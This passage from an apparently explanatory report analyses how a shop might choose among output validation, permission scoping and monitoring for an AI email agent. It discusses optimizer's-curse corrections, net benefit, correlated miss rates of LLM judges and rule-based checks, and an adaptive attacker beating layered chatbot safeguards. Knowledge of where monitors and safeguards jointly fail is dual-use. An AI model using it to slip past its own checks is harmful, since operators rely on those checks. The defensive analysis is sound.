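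James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. With three equally good options, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If that standard deviation is 0.5 on a natural-log scale, the option would look about 1.5 times as good as it is. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For options one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* raised the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

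The optimizer's curse makes the chosen option's estimate too high, but as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, that doesn't make the choice wrong. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. When some estimates are much less certain than others, the choice can be wrong too. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have been altered by dice rolls, and one is labelled 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

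Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of what returns are plausible before seeing the test. If both are normal on the log scale, the correction is:

corrected log return = prior mean + w × (estimated log return − prior mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

σ is the log error of the estimate, and τ is the spread of true log returns among comparable defences. In the example of ten identical defences, τ is zero, so the correction brings every estimate back to 2. If τ were 0.5, w would be one half and the winner's estimate would fall from 4.3 to 2.9. A better-tested defence with a log error of 0.1 would rank first, because its estimate would fall only from 3.5 to 3.4.

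The correction requires a prior and a realistic error for each estimate. A company with many past results can estimate the prior from them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. A simple correction brought estimates 12% closer to the repeated results than the uncorrected first results were. A version that corrects extreme results less strongly brought them 21% closer, because the simple one had pulled the real successes down too far. In simulations where a few true effects were very large, the simple correction could do worse than no correction.

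The shop has no records of past defences, so its prior would be partly a guess. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object to the method on similar grounds. But leaving the estimates unadjusted also involves a guess, that a return of 50 is as plausible in advance as a return of 2. The shop could try two or three priors and see whether the same defence ranks first each time.

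A prior does not correct for every kind of selection. If a vendor tests one product many times and publishes only the good results, Mudd and colleagues' analysis implies that the buyer must also adjust for the unpublished tests. The shop should therefore ask how many tests the vendor ran.

Alternatively, the shop could test the winner again on fresh attacks and use only the new result. This works when the test measures the outcome directly, but not when a model predicts it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data built so that no method could achieve higher employment than random placement. Standard methods, which use a predictive model both to choose placements and to estimate their benefit, estimated gains of around 60%. Training separate models on separate data for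 the two steps does not reliably solve the problem, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. Of the 55 papers reviewed in the study, 53 relied on model-based estimates. The shop could make this mistake if it used a model to predict which check would work best for each type of email, then used that model or a similar one to calculate the savings.

### The move to net benefit in health economics

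Health economists traditionally report an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) it provides. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* (1998) argued that confidence intervals for such ratios are often inappropriate and proposed another framework. In its monetary form, the analyst multiplies the extra QALYs by the most the health service would pay for one QALY, then subtracts the extra cost.

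*Cost-effectiveness of telehealth for patients with depression* reports a British trial of telephone and online support that cost an extra £168 per patient and added 0.001 QALYs, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.026. The ratio was £132,630 per QALY. It would be about £6,500 at the top of the interval and about −£7,300 at the bottom, and its size grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. The researchers therefore gave no interval for the ratio. They reported a net benefit of −£143 at £20,000 per QALY and a 30% chance that the service was cost-effective.

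Estimates of net benefit can also be wrong. The trial's published interval, −£164 to −£122, is hard to reconcile with that 30% chance. The uncertainty in QALYs alone would move the net benefit by about £500 in either direction.

Return on control divides by cost, so it has the same problem when a defence might save money overall. A return of −5 could describe a defence that saves $10,000 and prevents $50,000 of losses, or one that costs $10,000 and adds $50,000 of losses. The net benefit is $60,000 for the first and −$60,000 for the second.

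Some health economists would keep the ratio. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, accepts that net benefit has important advantages but sees no serious harm in reporting both. The ratio lets readers decide for themselves what a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is worth, whereas net benefit depends on the value the analyst chose. This argument matters little for the shop, because its losses and costs are both measured in dollars.

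Andrews (2025), in *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties*, argues that ratios can mislead. In his theoretical model, a decision-maker who averages several uncertain ratios can make errors that using net benefit would avoid. These errors come from uncertain health benefits, not uncertain costs, and usually mean that too few treatments win approval. His ratios divide cost by benefit. Return on control divides benefit by cost, so uncertain costs cause the error instead, and the shop would tend to buy too much. Andrews did not test real committees, but the arithmetic is the same as in the example of 3.75 and 2.4.

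### Reporting the uncertainty

The shop can report each defence's expected net benefit, an interval around it, and the probability that the defence pays for itself. The table uses a log error of 0.8 for the reduction in expected loss, keeps the average reductions the same as before, and treats costs as known. Its intervals are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

| Defence | Expected net benefit | 95% interval | Probability of paying for itself |
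|---|---|---|---|
| V | $93,000 | −$25,000 to $440,000 | 83% |
| P | $82,500 | −$20,000 to $380,000 | 85% |
| M | $47,000 | −$40,000 to $295,000 | 65% |

All three intervals include a loss, which the returns of 2.98, 3.20 and 1.89 don't show. P is slightly more likely than V to pay for itself, but V has the higher expected net benefit. The rankings differ because the probability doesn't reflect how much the shop gains or loses.

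A manager may want more than a dollar back for each dollar spent. Health economists handle such requirements with an acceptability curve, which plots the probability that a treatment is worth its price against the most the buyer would pay for a unit of health, such as a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Each point on the curve is the share of simulated pairs of costs and benefits that meet the buyer's limit (*Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*). In *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)*, a study of a treatment for heart failure after a heart attack, the probability rises from about 20% at €50,000 per QALY to 73% at €100,000. For P, the probability is 85% that each dollar prevents at least $1 of losses and 57% that it prevents at least $2.

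The shop may also care whether it can afford the defence. In *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks (2021) calculated the probability that a breast cancer drug was both cost-effective and affordable. With the smallest budget they considered, that probability barely exceeded 20%, even if the buyer was willing to pay a million Swiss francs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). If P's cost could rise well above $37,500, the shop should calculate the probability that P is both cost-effective and within its budget.

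A loss exceedance curve shows the chance that losses will be greater than any given amount. Moulton and colleagues drew these curves for each type of attack. The curves with NeMo Guardrails lie almost on top of those without a defence, which is a reason to doubt the 0.05. For the shop, two points on the curve are enough to show a difference between V and P. These points come from the earlier example, in which one successful attack in 100 costs $802,000, or $302,000 with P, and the rest cost $2,000.

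| Defence | Expected annual loss | Chance of losing over $100,000 in a year | Chance of losing over $500,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 18% | 18% |
| V | $60,000 | 6% | 6% |
| P | $80,000 | 15% | 1% |

V has the lower expected loss, but a shop that a $500,000 loss would bankrupt has good reason to prefer P.

### Whether a rough ratio beats judgement

Defenders of such calculations reply that a rough number is better than none. In *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, Bruce Schneier (2008) concedes that security teams often lack good data, but argues that people misjudge rare events and respond to stories more than evidence, so they should formalise their decisions anyway. Some of his readers objected that calculations without reliable measurements are meaningless, and one warned that managers treat conclusions based on assumptions as "written in stone".

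Smith and Winkler's results allow a partial test of whether a rough ratio is better than guessing. Suppose three defences have true returns of 1.2, 2 and 3.3. Choosing at random would find the best one 33% of the time. Choosing the one with the highest estimate would find it 73% of the time if the estimates had an independent log error of 0.5, and half the time if the log error were 1.25, which allows errors of more than tenfold in either direction. In this example, even a rough ratio is much better than guessing.

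But experienced staff don't choose at random. If their own estimates of the three returns had a log error of 0.5 and the calculated ratio had a log error of 1.25, the shop would do better to trust the staff. The calculation also depends on judgement, because people have to estimate the number of attacks and the average loss when records are missing. Its main advantage is that someone else can check each of those figures separately.

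The shop can rank defences more reliably than the wide intervals suggest, because an error in the number of attacks affects all the defences equally. Suppose the true returns are the ones the shop calculated, and each estimate has an independent log error of 0.2. A fresh set of estimates would rank P above M 97% of the time, but above V only 60% of the time. A rough ratio is therefore enough to separate P from M, but not to choose between P and V. Net benefit uses the same estimates, so the fact that rough numbers can be useful is no reason to prefer the ratio over net benefit.

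## How overlapping and correlated defences distort the ratio

Used alone, output validation (V) has a return on control of 2.98, permission scoping (P) has 3.20 and monitoring (M) has 1.89. The shop should not necessarily buy all three just because each return is above 1.

Defences often stop the same attacks, so a second defence has less left to prevent. They may also miss the same attacks, and then more gets through than testing each defence separately would suggest. However, an error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong number of attacks, does not change how the defences rank.

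### What a second defence adds

A defence's added reduction is how much further the expected loss falls when the defence is added to those already in place. In the table, the shop buys P first, then V, then M. We assume that each defence removes the same share of the remaining loss as it would of the original $200,000.

| Defence added | Already in place | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Added reduction | Return on control |
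|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | None | $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | 3.20 |
| V | P | $80,000 | $24,000 | $56,000 | 1.19 |
| M | P and V | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0.23 |

V's net benefit is $93,000 on its own but only $9,000 after P. M would cost $41,000 a year more than it saves.

A defence's return also depends on the order of purchase. If the shop buys V first, $60,000 of expected loss remains. P would then prevent $36,000 of it for $37,500, a return of 0.96. P has the highest return of the three as a first purchase but loses money as an addition to V. Costs can overlap as well. If reusing a collection of attack emails made for V saved 5 of the 25 days needed to build P, P would cost $34,000 a year and its return after V would be 1.06.

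Published returns have the same problem. Moulton and colleagues tested access control and redaction separately, and found that they reduced expected loss by $294,746 and $179,287. Together that is $474,033, more than the undefended system's entire expected loss of $313,712, so the two reductions overlap. Access control alone leaves $18,966 of expected loss. Even if redaction removed all of that, its return would be 0.63, not the published 5.97.

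The true figure is probably lower still, because redaction substantially reduced only personal data attacks and attack generation. If it removed the same shares of the loss that access control leaves in those two classes, it would prevent about $5,100, a return of 0.17. If redaction came first, access control would keep much more of its value, preventing about $121,000 of the $134,425 loss that redaction leaves, a return of 4.0.

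Du and colleagues directly measured how much each of RATION's four controls further reduced attack success by switching them on one after another. On AgentDyn, the last control, a set of limits on accumulated behaviour, cut the attack success rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, but benign utility also fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. On DTap's telecommunications tasks, the attack success rate stayed at 6.4% when the last control was added.

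### The joint miss rate

The return of 1.19 for adding V after P holds only if V stops the same share of the attacks that P misses as it does of all attacks. To check this, the shop needs the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that both defences let through.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates. For each attack, record a 1 for a defence that misses it and a 0 for a defence that stops it. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both defences miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. If the defences fail independently, that average is p₁p₂. Otherwise it differs from p₁p₂ by the covariance, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

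joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two miss rates, so ρ can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal.

To apply the formula to the shop, suppose that every successful attack would cost the same and that each defence either stops an attack completely or misses it. V then misses 30% of attacks and P misses 40%.

| Correlation between V's and P's misses | Joint miss rate | Remaining loss | V's added reduction after P | V's return after P |
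|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0% | $0 | $80,000 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 12% | $24,000 | $56,000 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | $33,000 | $47,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | $46,450 | $33,550 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30% | $60,000 | $20,000 | 0.43 |

A correlation of only 0.2 is enough to cancel V's net benefit after P.

The formula also shows how stopping the same attacks differs from missing the same attacks. Of every 100 attacks, V stops 70 and P stops 60, so both must stop at least 30 of the same ones. Both stop 42 if they fail independently, and 53 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. Defences this effective always overlap, and a positive correlation increases the overlap.

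The shop can measure the joint miss rate by testing both defences on the same attacks and recording each verdict. If 24 of 200 attacks got past both, the estimate would be 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. V only breaks even at 16.5%, which is within that interval, so the shop would need a larger test to be confident that V is worth adding.

The range of possible combined failure rates widens as defences are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

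With three or more defences, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine what share of attacks gets past all of them. Suppose attacks fall into four equal groups, and three defences all miss group 1. The first defence also misses group 2, the second misses group 3 and the third misses group 4. Each defence misses 50% of attacks, and each pair jointly misses 25%, just as independent defences would. But 25% of attacks also get past all three, twice the 12.5% expected if the defences were independent.

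### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different defences miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command. Of these, 560 were labelled as harmful enough to block, 379 as acceptable and 180 as calling for a warning. Yang left the last group out of the error rates. The defences were a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text, and four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). No attacker adapted the actions to get past the defences.

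| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43, while those of the rules and the judge were almost uncorrelated. A team that chose the two defences with the lowest miss rates would pick the two judges and let through four times as many harmful actions as it would with the rules and one judge.

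The difference also affects the return on a second defence. If the shop's attacks followed the same pattern, one judge would leave about $21,000 of the $200,000 expected loss. Adding a second judge would prevent $10,700 of that remainder, while adding the rules instead would prevent $18,600 and use no tokens.

Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent defences by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the defences' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges in the table are equivalent to 1.3 independent defences, and the rules plus one judge are equivalent to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek model was equivalent to 1.26.

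This matters to the shop because V and M would both use language models to judge emails. Suppose V relies mainly on its judge and misses 30% of attacks, while M's scoring misses 20%. If their misses were independent, M would detect 80% of the attacks that got past V. If their misses had a correlation of 0.43, M would detect only 54% of those attacks, and its return after P and V would fall from 0.23 to about 0.15.

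The rules' apparent independence warrants caution because it rests on very few joint misses, and Yang's formal tests could not establish it. Yang also developed the software that contains the rules, and all three collections of actions came from the same project. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairing the rules with a judge on these snippets gave a result about midway between complete dependence and independence, which was still closer to independence than pairs of judges came.

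Anyone repeating such a test should record which model produces each verdict. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name stored with each response.

### Why defences miss the same attacks

Two judges may fail together because they share a weakness, or because some attacks are hard for any defence to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to the difficulty of the attacks, depending on how the calculation measures difficulty and defines a miss. The data do not show what causes the rest.

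In the 1980s, researchers studied the same problem in redundant software, where several teams write the same program separately so that one version can work when another fails. As Yang recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written versions fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which the versions did not fail independently.

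Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard, and two defences each miss 10% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones. Each defence misses 30% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 9%. But even if the defences fail independently within each half, together they miss 1% of the easy attacks and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The extra 4 percentage points equal the variance of the miss rate across attacks (0.2² = 0.04).

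Littlewood and Miller later modelled versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, where an input that is hard for one version may be easy for another. If one defence misses 10% of the first half of attacks and 50% of the second, and the other does the reverse, only 5% of attacks get past both. This is a good reason to combine a judge with fixed rules, as long as the rules recognise attacks that the judge tends to miss.

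In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) give an invented example with three layers: the model's own refusals, a check on the user's message and a check on the output. Together, the layers let through 6% of attacks in the user's message but 42% of those hidden in a retrieved document, which the message check cannot detect. If the two types are equally common, 24% of attacks get through, whereas multiplying the layers' average miss rates would give about 20%.

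### When a better defence adds nothing

Yang also tested what each defence adds to three judges. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the added defence caught, then summed the counts. The rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, if an action passed to a person counts as missed.

An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total of 86 did not change. Nearly all of the pack's new catches came from one collection, where all four judges had already caught them all. If the shop already had such judges, spending ten days building a similar pack would cost it $7,000 a year without reducing its loss. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught nine that a trio had missed.

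The results also depend on how the test counts escalations. GPT-5.5 passed 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught, which makes it by far the best judge, but 9.8% if they count as missed, which is ordinary. The choice of counting method reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most.

The right count depends on how well reviewers judge the escalated actions, and Yang's test had no reviewers. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers refused the same share of the 47 escalated actions, the true miss rate would be 8.7%. The shop would also have to pay for the reviews, so if it gives V credit for escalations, it should include the staff time in V's cost.

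The rules did much worse on unfamiliar actions. They missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the collections, but the developers had tuned the rules on one and added missing rules after testing on the other. In the third collection, which covered subjects such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, the rules missed 52.9%. A defence with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their failures are independent. In the shop's example, adding the rules to one judge would then prevent about $9,900 in losses, slightly less than the $10,700 prevented by adding a second judge.

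Yang's direct comparisons show the same loss of advantage. When escalations were counted as misses, rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on one of the familiar collections, but in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar one. The shop should therefore measure joint misses on attacks that the developers had not seen when they wrote the rules.

### Defences tested as a complete system

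Attackers can make correlation worse by searching for attacks that every defence misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trace this concern to Littlewood and Strigini's 2004 work, which extended the research on redundant software to security. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for a chatbot, separately and together, using an automated attacker that adapted to each arrangement. The chatbot ran on Vicuna-7B, a small, now old open model.

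The estimates in the table come from testing each safeguard alone. For attacks, the estimate is the share of harmful requests on which every safeguard failed. For harmless requests, it is the share that at least one safeguard refused.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks, estimated | Successful attacks, measured | Harmless requests refused, estimated | Harmless requests refused, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
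| Strongest safeguard alone | – | 3% | – | 26% |
| The other six together | 47% | 57% | 56% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 2% | 60% | 83% |

For the six weaker safeguards, the separate tests underestimated both the remaining risk and the cost. The best of the six allowed 65% of attacks to succeed. Based on the separate tests, adding the other five should have lowered this by 17 percentage points, but it fell by only 7. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did on its own.

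The strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding the other six lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. Those harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so a shop's ordinary emails should cause far fewer refusals.

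Correlated false alarms help the operator, because two defences that block the same honest request inconvenience the customer only once. If the seven safeguards had refused requests independently, at least one would have refused 81% of the harmless requests. Their refusals overlapped, which lowered the estimate to 60%. But out of the 100 requests, the complete system refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of the safeguards change the model's instructions or input, so they can cause new refusals in combination. The shop should therefore test V and P together before adding up their false alarms.

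Two defences can have highly correlated results without sharing a weakness. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their results matched perfectly. Repeated runs of the same attack against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. A team should therefore also test the undefended model, to avoid attributing to its defences a correlation that comes from the attacks.

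The miss rates also depend on the attacker. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks by one automated attacker and 19% by another, though the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A joint miss rate measured against one attacker may likewise not hold against others.

### Guessing the correlation

A team that has not tested its defences together may try to allow for correlation with an assumed factor. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) does this for a proposed seven-layer defence of government chatbots. Four of the layers would act against attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. Patil estimates from earlier research that these layers miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of such attacks. If the layers are independent, 0.045% of the attacks get past all four.

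Patil recognises that several layers depend on the meaning of the text and may fail together, and adjusts the result with this formula:

joint miss rate = (rate if independent)^(1 − ρ) × (highest single miss rate)^ρ

When ρ is 0.5, the formula gives √(0.00045 × 0.30), or about 1.2%, which is 26 times the original figure, but Patil's table lists 3.5%. At 0.7, the formula gives 4.3%, but the table lists 8.2%. The 8.2% can't be right if the single miss rates are correct, because the best layer alone would let through only 5%.

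The formula has the same fault at high values of ρ. When ρ is 1, it gives 30%, the miss rate of the weakest layer, although the joint miss rate can't exceed the strongest layer's 5%. Using the lowest miss rate in the formula instead of the highest would fix this and give 0.47% when ρ is 0.5. The factor also differs from the correlation in the joint miss rate formula, so a team cannot use Yang's 0.43 for it.

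When ρ is 0.5 or less, the defences together remove more than 96% of the expected loss whichever of these figures is right, but the remaining loss varies widely. An agency that would expect to lose $1 billion without any defence would still expect to lose $450,000 at a joint miss rate of 0.045%, $12 million at 1.2% and $35 million at 3.5%.

Patil also simulated four of the layers, though not the same four. The simulated layers missed 27% of adversarial scenarios overall but caught all the gradually escalating attacks. Even if the calculation for gradual attacks is sound, it does not describe the full range of attacks that a public chatbot would face.

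### Shared errors and priority lists

When the estimates for all the defences use the same wrong number of attacks, the error matters more for a defence added to others. P alone pays for itself above about 31 attacks a year, but V is worth adding to P only above about 84.

Shared uncertainty also makes the combined benefit of several defences less predictable. A common practice is to give each option a priority score and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) shows that this generally fails to maximise the benefit when the options' risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. Scoring systems for software vulnerabilities, terrorism risk and business risk ignore these correlations.

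Suppose a company can afford two of three defences, which cost the same and address different risks. Defences A and B rely on the same judge, which has a 50% chance of detecting next year's attacks. If it does, A and B will each prevent $100,000 of losses; otherwise, neither will prevent any. Defence C relies on fixed rules and has an independent 50% chance of preventing $90,000 of losses.

A company following a priority list would choose A and B, which prevent $100,000 in losses on average but have a 50% chance of preventing nothing. A and C prevent $95,000 on average, with only a 25% chance of preventing nothing. A company that could not survive a year in which its defences prevented nothing should choose A and C.

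If the company cared only about its average loss, the list would be right in this example, because the three defences address different risks and their reductions add up. When defences stop the same attacks, as V and P do, a list of stand-alone returns can be wrong even by that measure.

Cox recommends portfolio methods, which evaluate whole sets of options and account for correlations. To use them, the shop needs estimates of how V, P and M perform together as well as separately. Recording every defence's result on the same attacks would provide most of these estimates, but the shop would also have to run the combined system to find effects such as the extra refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured.

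## Choosing a set of defences when the ratios are unreliable

The shop can buy output validation (V), permission scoping (P), monitoring (M), any combination of them, or nothing, which makes eight possible packages. Because the defences overlap, their separate returns don't show which package is best. A more reliable procedure is to start with the protections the shop must have regardless of their return, then compare whole packages by net benefit. The shop then works out how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the choice, and pays for a test only if the result could change that choice.

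### Minimum requirements

Some protections are legal duties. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. The factors they must consider include the cost of implementation, the state of the art, the purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. A low return on control therefore does not by itself justify leaving customers' addresses exposed. The return also includes only the shop's losses, not the harm to customers that the regulation requires the shop to consider.

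Limits on irreversible or unbounded actions also belong here. Some losses, such as those of a trading agent that can lose any amount, have no reliable average, so a fixed limit in code is safer than an estimate. The shop could let its agent refund only the sender's own orders, open only one customer's record per request, and issue at most $10,000 of automatic refunds a day. If nobody reads an alert for three days over a weekend, the daily limit would keep a theft to about $30,000. The shop can't take back an address once the agent has emailed it, so the limit on records has to take effect before the agent sends its reply.

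The shop can calculate what a requirement costs. If P were the only way to enforce these limits, four packages would remain, and the best of them would have a net benefit $1,500 a year below that of the best package overall. That cost is low, but the list of requirements should stay short, because a team that requires every useful defence has nothing left to compare.

### Comparing whole packages

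The table assumes that the defences miss attacks independently.

| Package | Annual cost | Remaining expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | $47,000 | $60,000 | $93,000 |
| P and V | $84,500 | $24,000 | $91,500 |
| P | $37,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| V and M | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| P and M | $90,500 | $40,000 | $69,500 |
| P, V and M | $137,500 | $12,000 | $50,500 |
| M | $53,000 | $100,000 | $47,000 |
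| None | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |

A shop that kept adding the defence with the best ratio would buy P first, then V, and stop before M. V alone would be slightly better, because P costs slightly more than it saves once V is in place, but the shop would never reconsider P. Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, advise managing risks together when the best decision about one depends on decisions about another. A small team can easily check every combination, since even ten defences make only 1,024.

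The $1,500 gap between the top two packages is far smaller than the error in the estimates. Reusing the attack emails collected for V would cut the cost of P to $34,000 and put the pair of V and P first, at $95,000. If the misses of V and P had a correlation of 0.2, the pair would fall to $82,500.

A cautious owner may have good reason to use both V and P. In the earlier example of rare large thefts, the chance of losing more than $500,000 in a year is about 6% with V alone and about 0.1% with both. If such a loss would close the business, $1,500 a year is a small price for making it much less likely. This reason for adding P doesn't apply to a shop that could absorb the loss.

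The owner can include this caution in the calculation with what Keisler and Linkov call a non-linear loss function, which gives large losses extra weight. For example, counting each dollar lost beyond $500,000 in a year twice adds about $20,000 a year to the expected loss with V alone, but only about $130 with both, so the pair becomes clearly better. Keisler and Linkov also point out that large swings in a defence's savings can be desirable. P saves most in the years when the shop would otherwise lose most, so its uneven savings make total losses steadier.

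Whoever approves the budget should see the packages too. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 members of the public to divide $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes, any of which could end humanity. Their goal was to maximise the chance of surviving all three, which is the product of the separate chances. Raising a 4% chance of survival to 9% is therefore worth more than raising a 40% chance to 80%, because 9% × 40% is larger than 4% × 80%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the catastrophes humanity was least likely to survive.

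Rewording the problem did not help. In one version, Elga and colleagues stated how many times higher each chance of survival would be with full funding. More people failed a comprehension check (59%, compared with about 34%), and those who passed chose no better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete allocations, each labelled with its overall risk, but they did not test this.

The participants were not experienced managers, and the effect depends on the probabilities. Elga agreed, in reply to readers, that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If the chances are 90% and 99%, raising the 90% chance slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the 99% chance by the same amount. But the shop example supports showing packages regardless of the experiment. A manager who sees returns of 2.98 and 3.20 may reasonably expect two good purchases, while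 the table shows that adding P to V loses a little money.

### Break-even points

The number of attempted attacks is the shop's least certain input, so it helps to calculate how many attempts would make each purchase pay for itself. Each attempt on the undefended agent has a 20% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so it costs $2,000 on average. P prevents 60% of that loss, or $1,200 per attempt, so it covers its $37,500 cost at about 31 attempts a year.

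| Purchase | Break-even attempts per year | Undefended loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 31 | $62,500 |
| V alone | 34 | $67,100 |
| V after P | 84 | $167,900 |
| P after V | 104 | $208,300 |
| M after both | 442 | $883,300 |

A break-even point is easier to judge than a ratio because it needs only a comparison. A fraud investigator who can't say whether the shop receives 60 hostile emails a year or 200 may still be sure that it receives more than 31 (about one every twelve days) and fewer than 442 (more than one a day). Those two judgements rule out buying nothing and buying all three. Calculating a return of 3.20 would have required an exact number of emails, and the result wouldn't show how far that number would have to change before the decision changed.

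These break-even points also give the best choice for each number of attempts: nothing below 31, P from 31 to 47, V from 48 to 104, P and V from 105 to 441, and all three above that. These ranges hold only if the other estimates are right. If a successful attack costs $5,000 instead of $10,000, every break-even point doubles, so the last column of the table is safer to use when the average loss is also uncertain.

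Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that experts cannot give useful probabilities for the actions of attackers who know things the experts don't. For example, a thief may have found a phrase that gets past V. Past counts can mislead as well. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US system for forecasting political crises, in which simple models that relied on past values came close to 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak of conflict. Likewise, a shop that assumes next year's attacks will match this year's will usually be about right, but it will fail to predict the spread of a new trick.

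Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means looking for a choice that does reasonably well over a range of conditions. If the shop found eight attacks in its planned count of old emails, the plausible range would be 43 to 197 attacks a year. Over that range, the net benefit of V alone is never more than $33,400 below that of the best package, and the net benefit of P and V together is never more than $22,900 below it. By this standard the pair is the safer choice, though it would lose the shop $8,800 a year if there were 43 attacks.

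### Pricing a test before buying

The shop can also ask what it would gain from better information. Suppose V's true reduction is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The average is still 70%, so the shop would choose V, but the best package is different in each case.

| V's reduction | V | P and V | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $133,000 | $107,500 | $82,500 |
| 50% | $53,000 | $75,500 | $82,500 |
| Average | $93,000 | $91,500 | $82,500 |

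A shop that knew the answer in advance would buy V in the first case and P in the second. Its average net benefit would be $107,750, compared with $93,000 without the information, so the information is worth $14,750 for one year, or twice that if the answer stays true for V's two-year life.

A real test is worth less than certainty about how well V works, but even a small test provides most of that value. If the shop tried ten new attacks on V, bought V if it stopped at least eight and otherwise bought P, the test would be worth about $12,200. The test has to come early, on a prototype or a vendor's trial version, because after 30 days of building V, the shop could save only its running costs by abandoning it.

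Information is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. The shop would buy V alone whether M's reduction is 40% or 60%, so it should not pay to find out which. Knowing whether the shop faces 50 or 150 attacks a year would be worth $8,250, because at 150 it would do better to buy both P and V. Counting the attacks in 100,000 old emails is worth doing, since it costs about $2,000 and would tell the two cases apart more than nine times in ten.

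### The Gordon–Loeb rule

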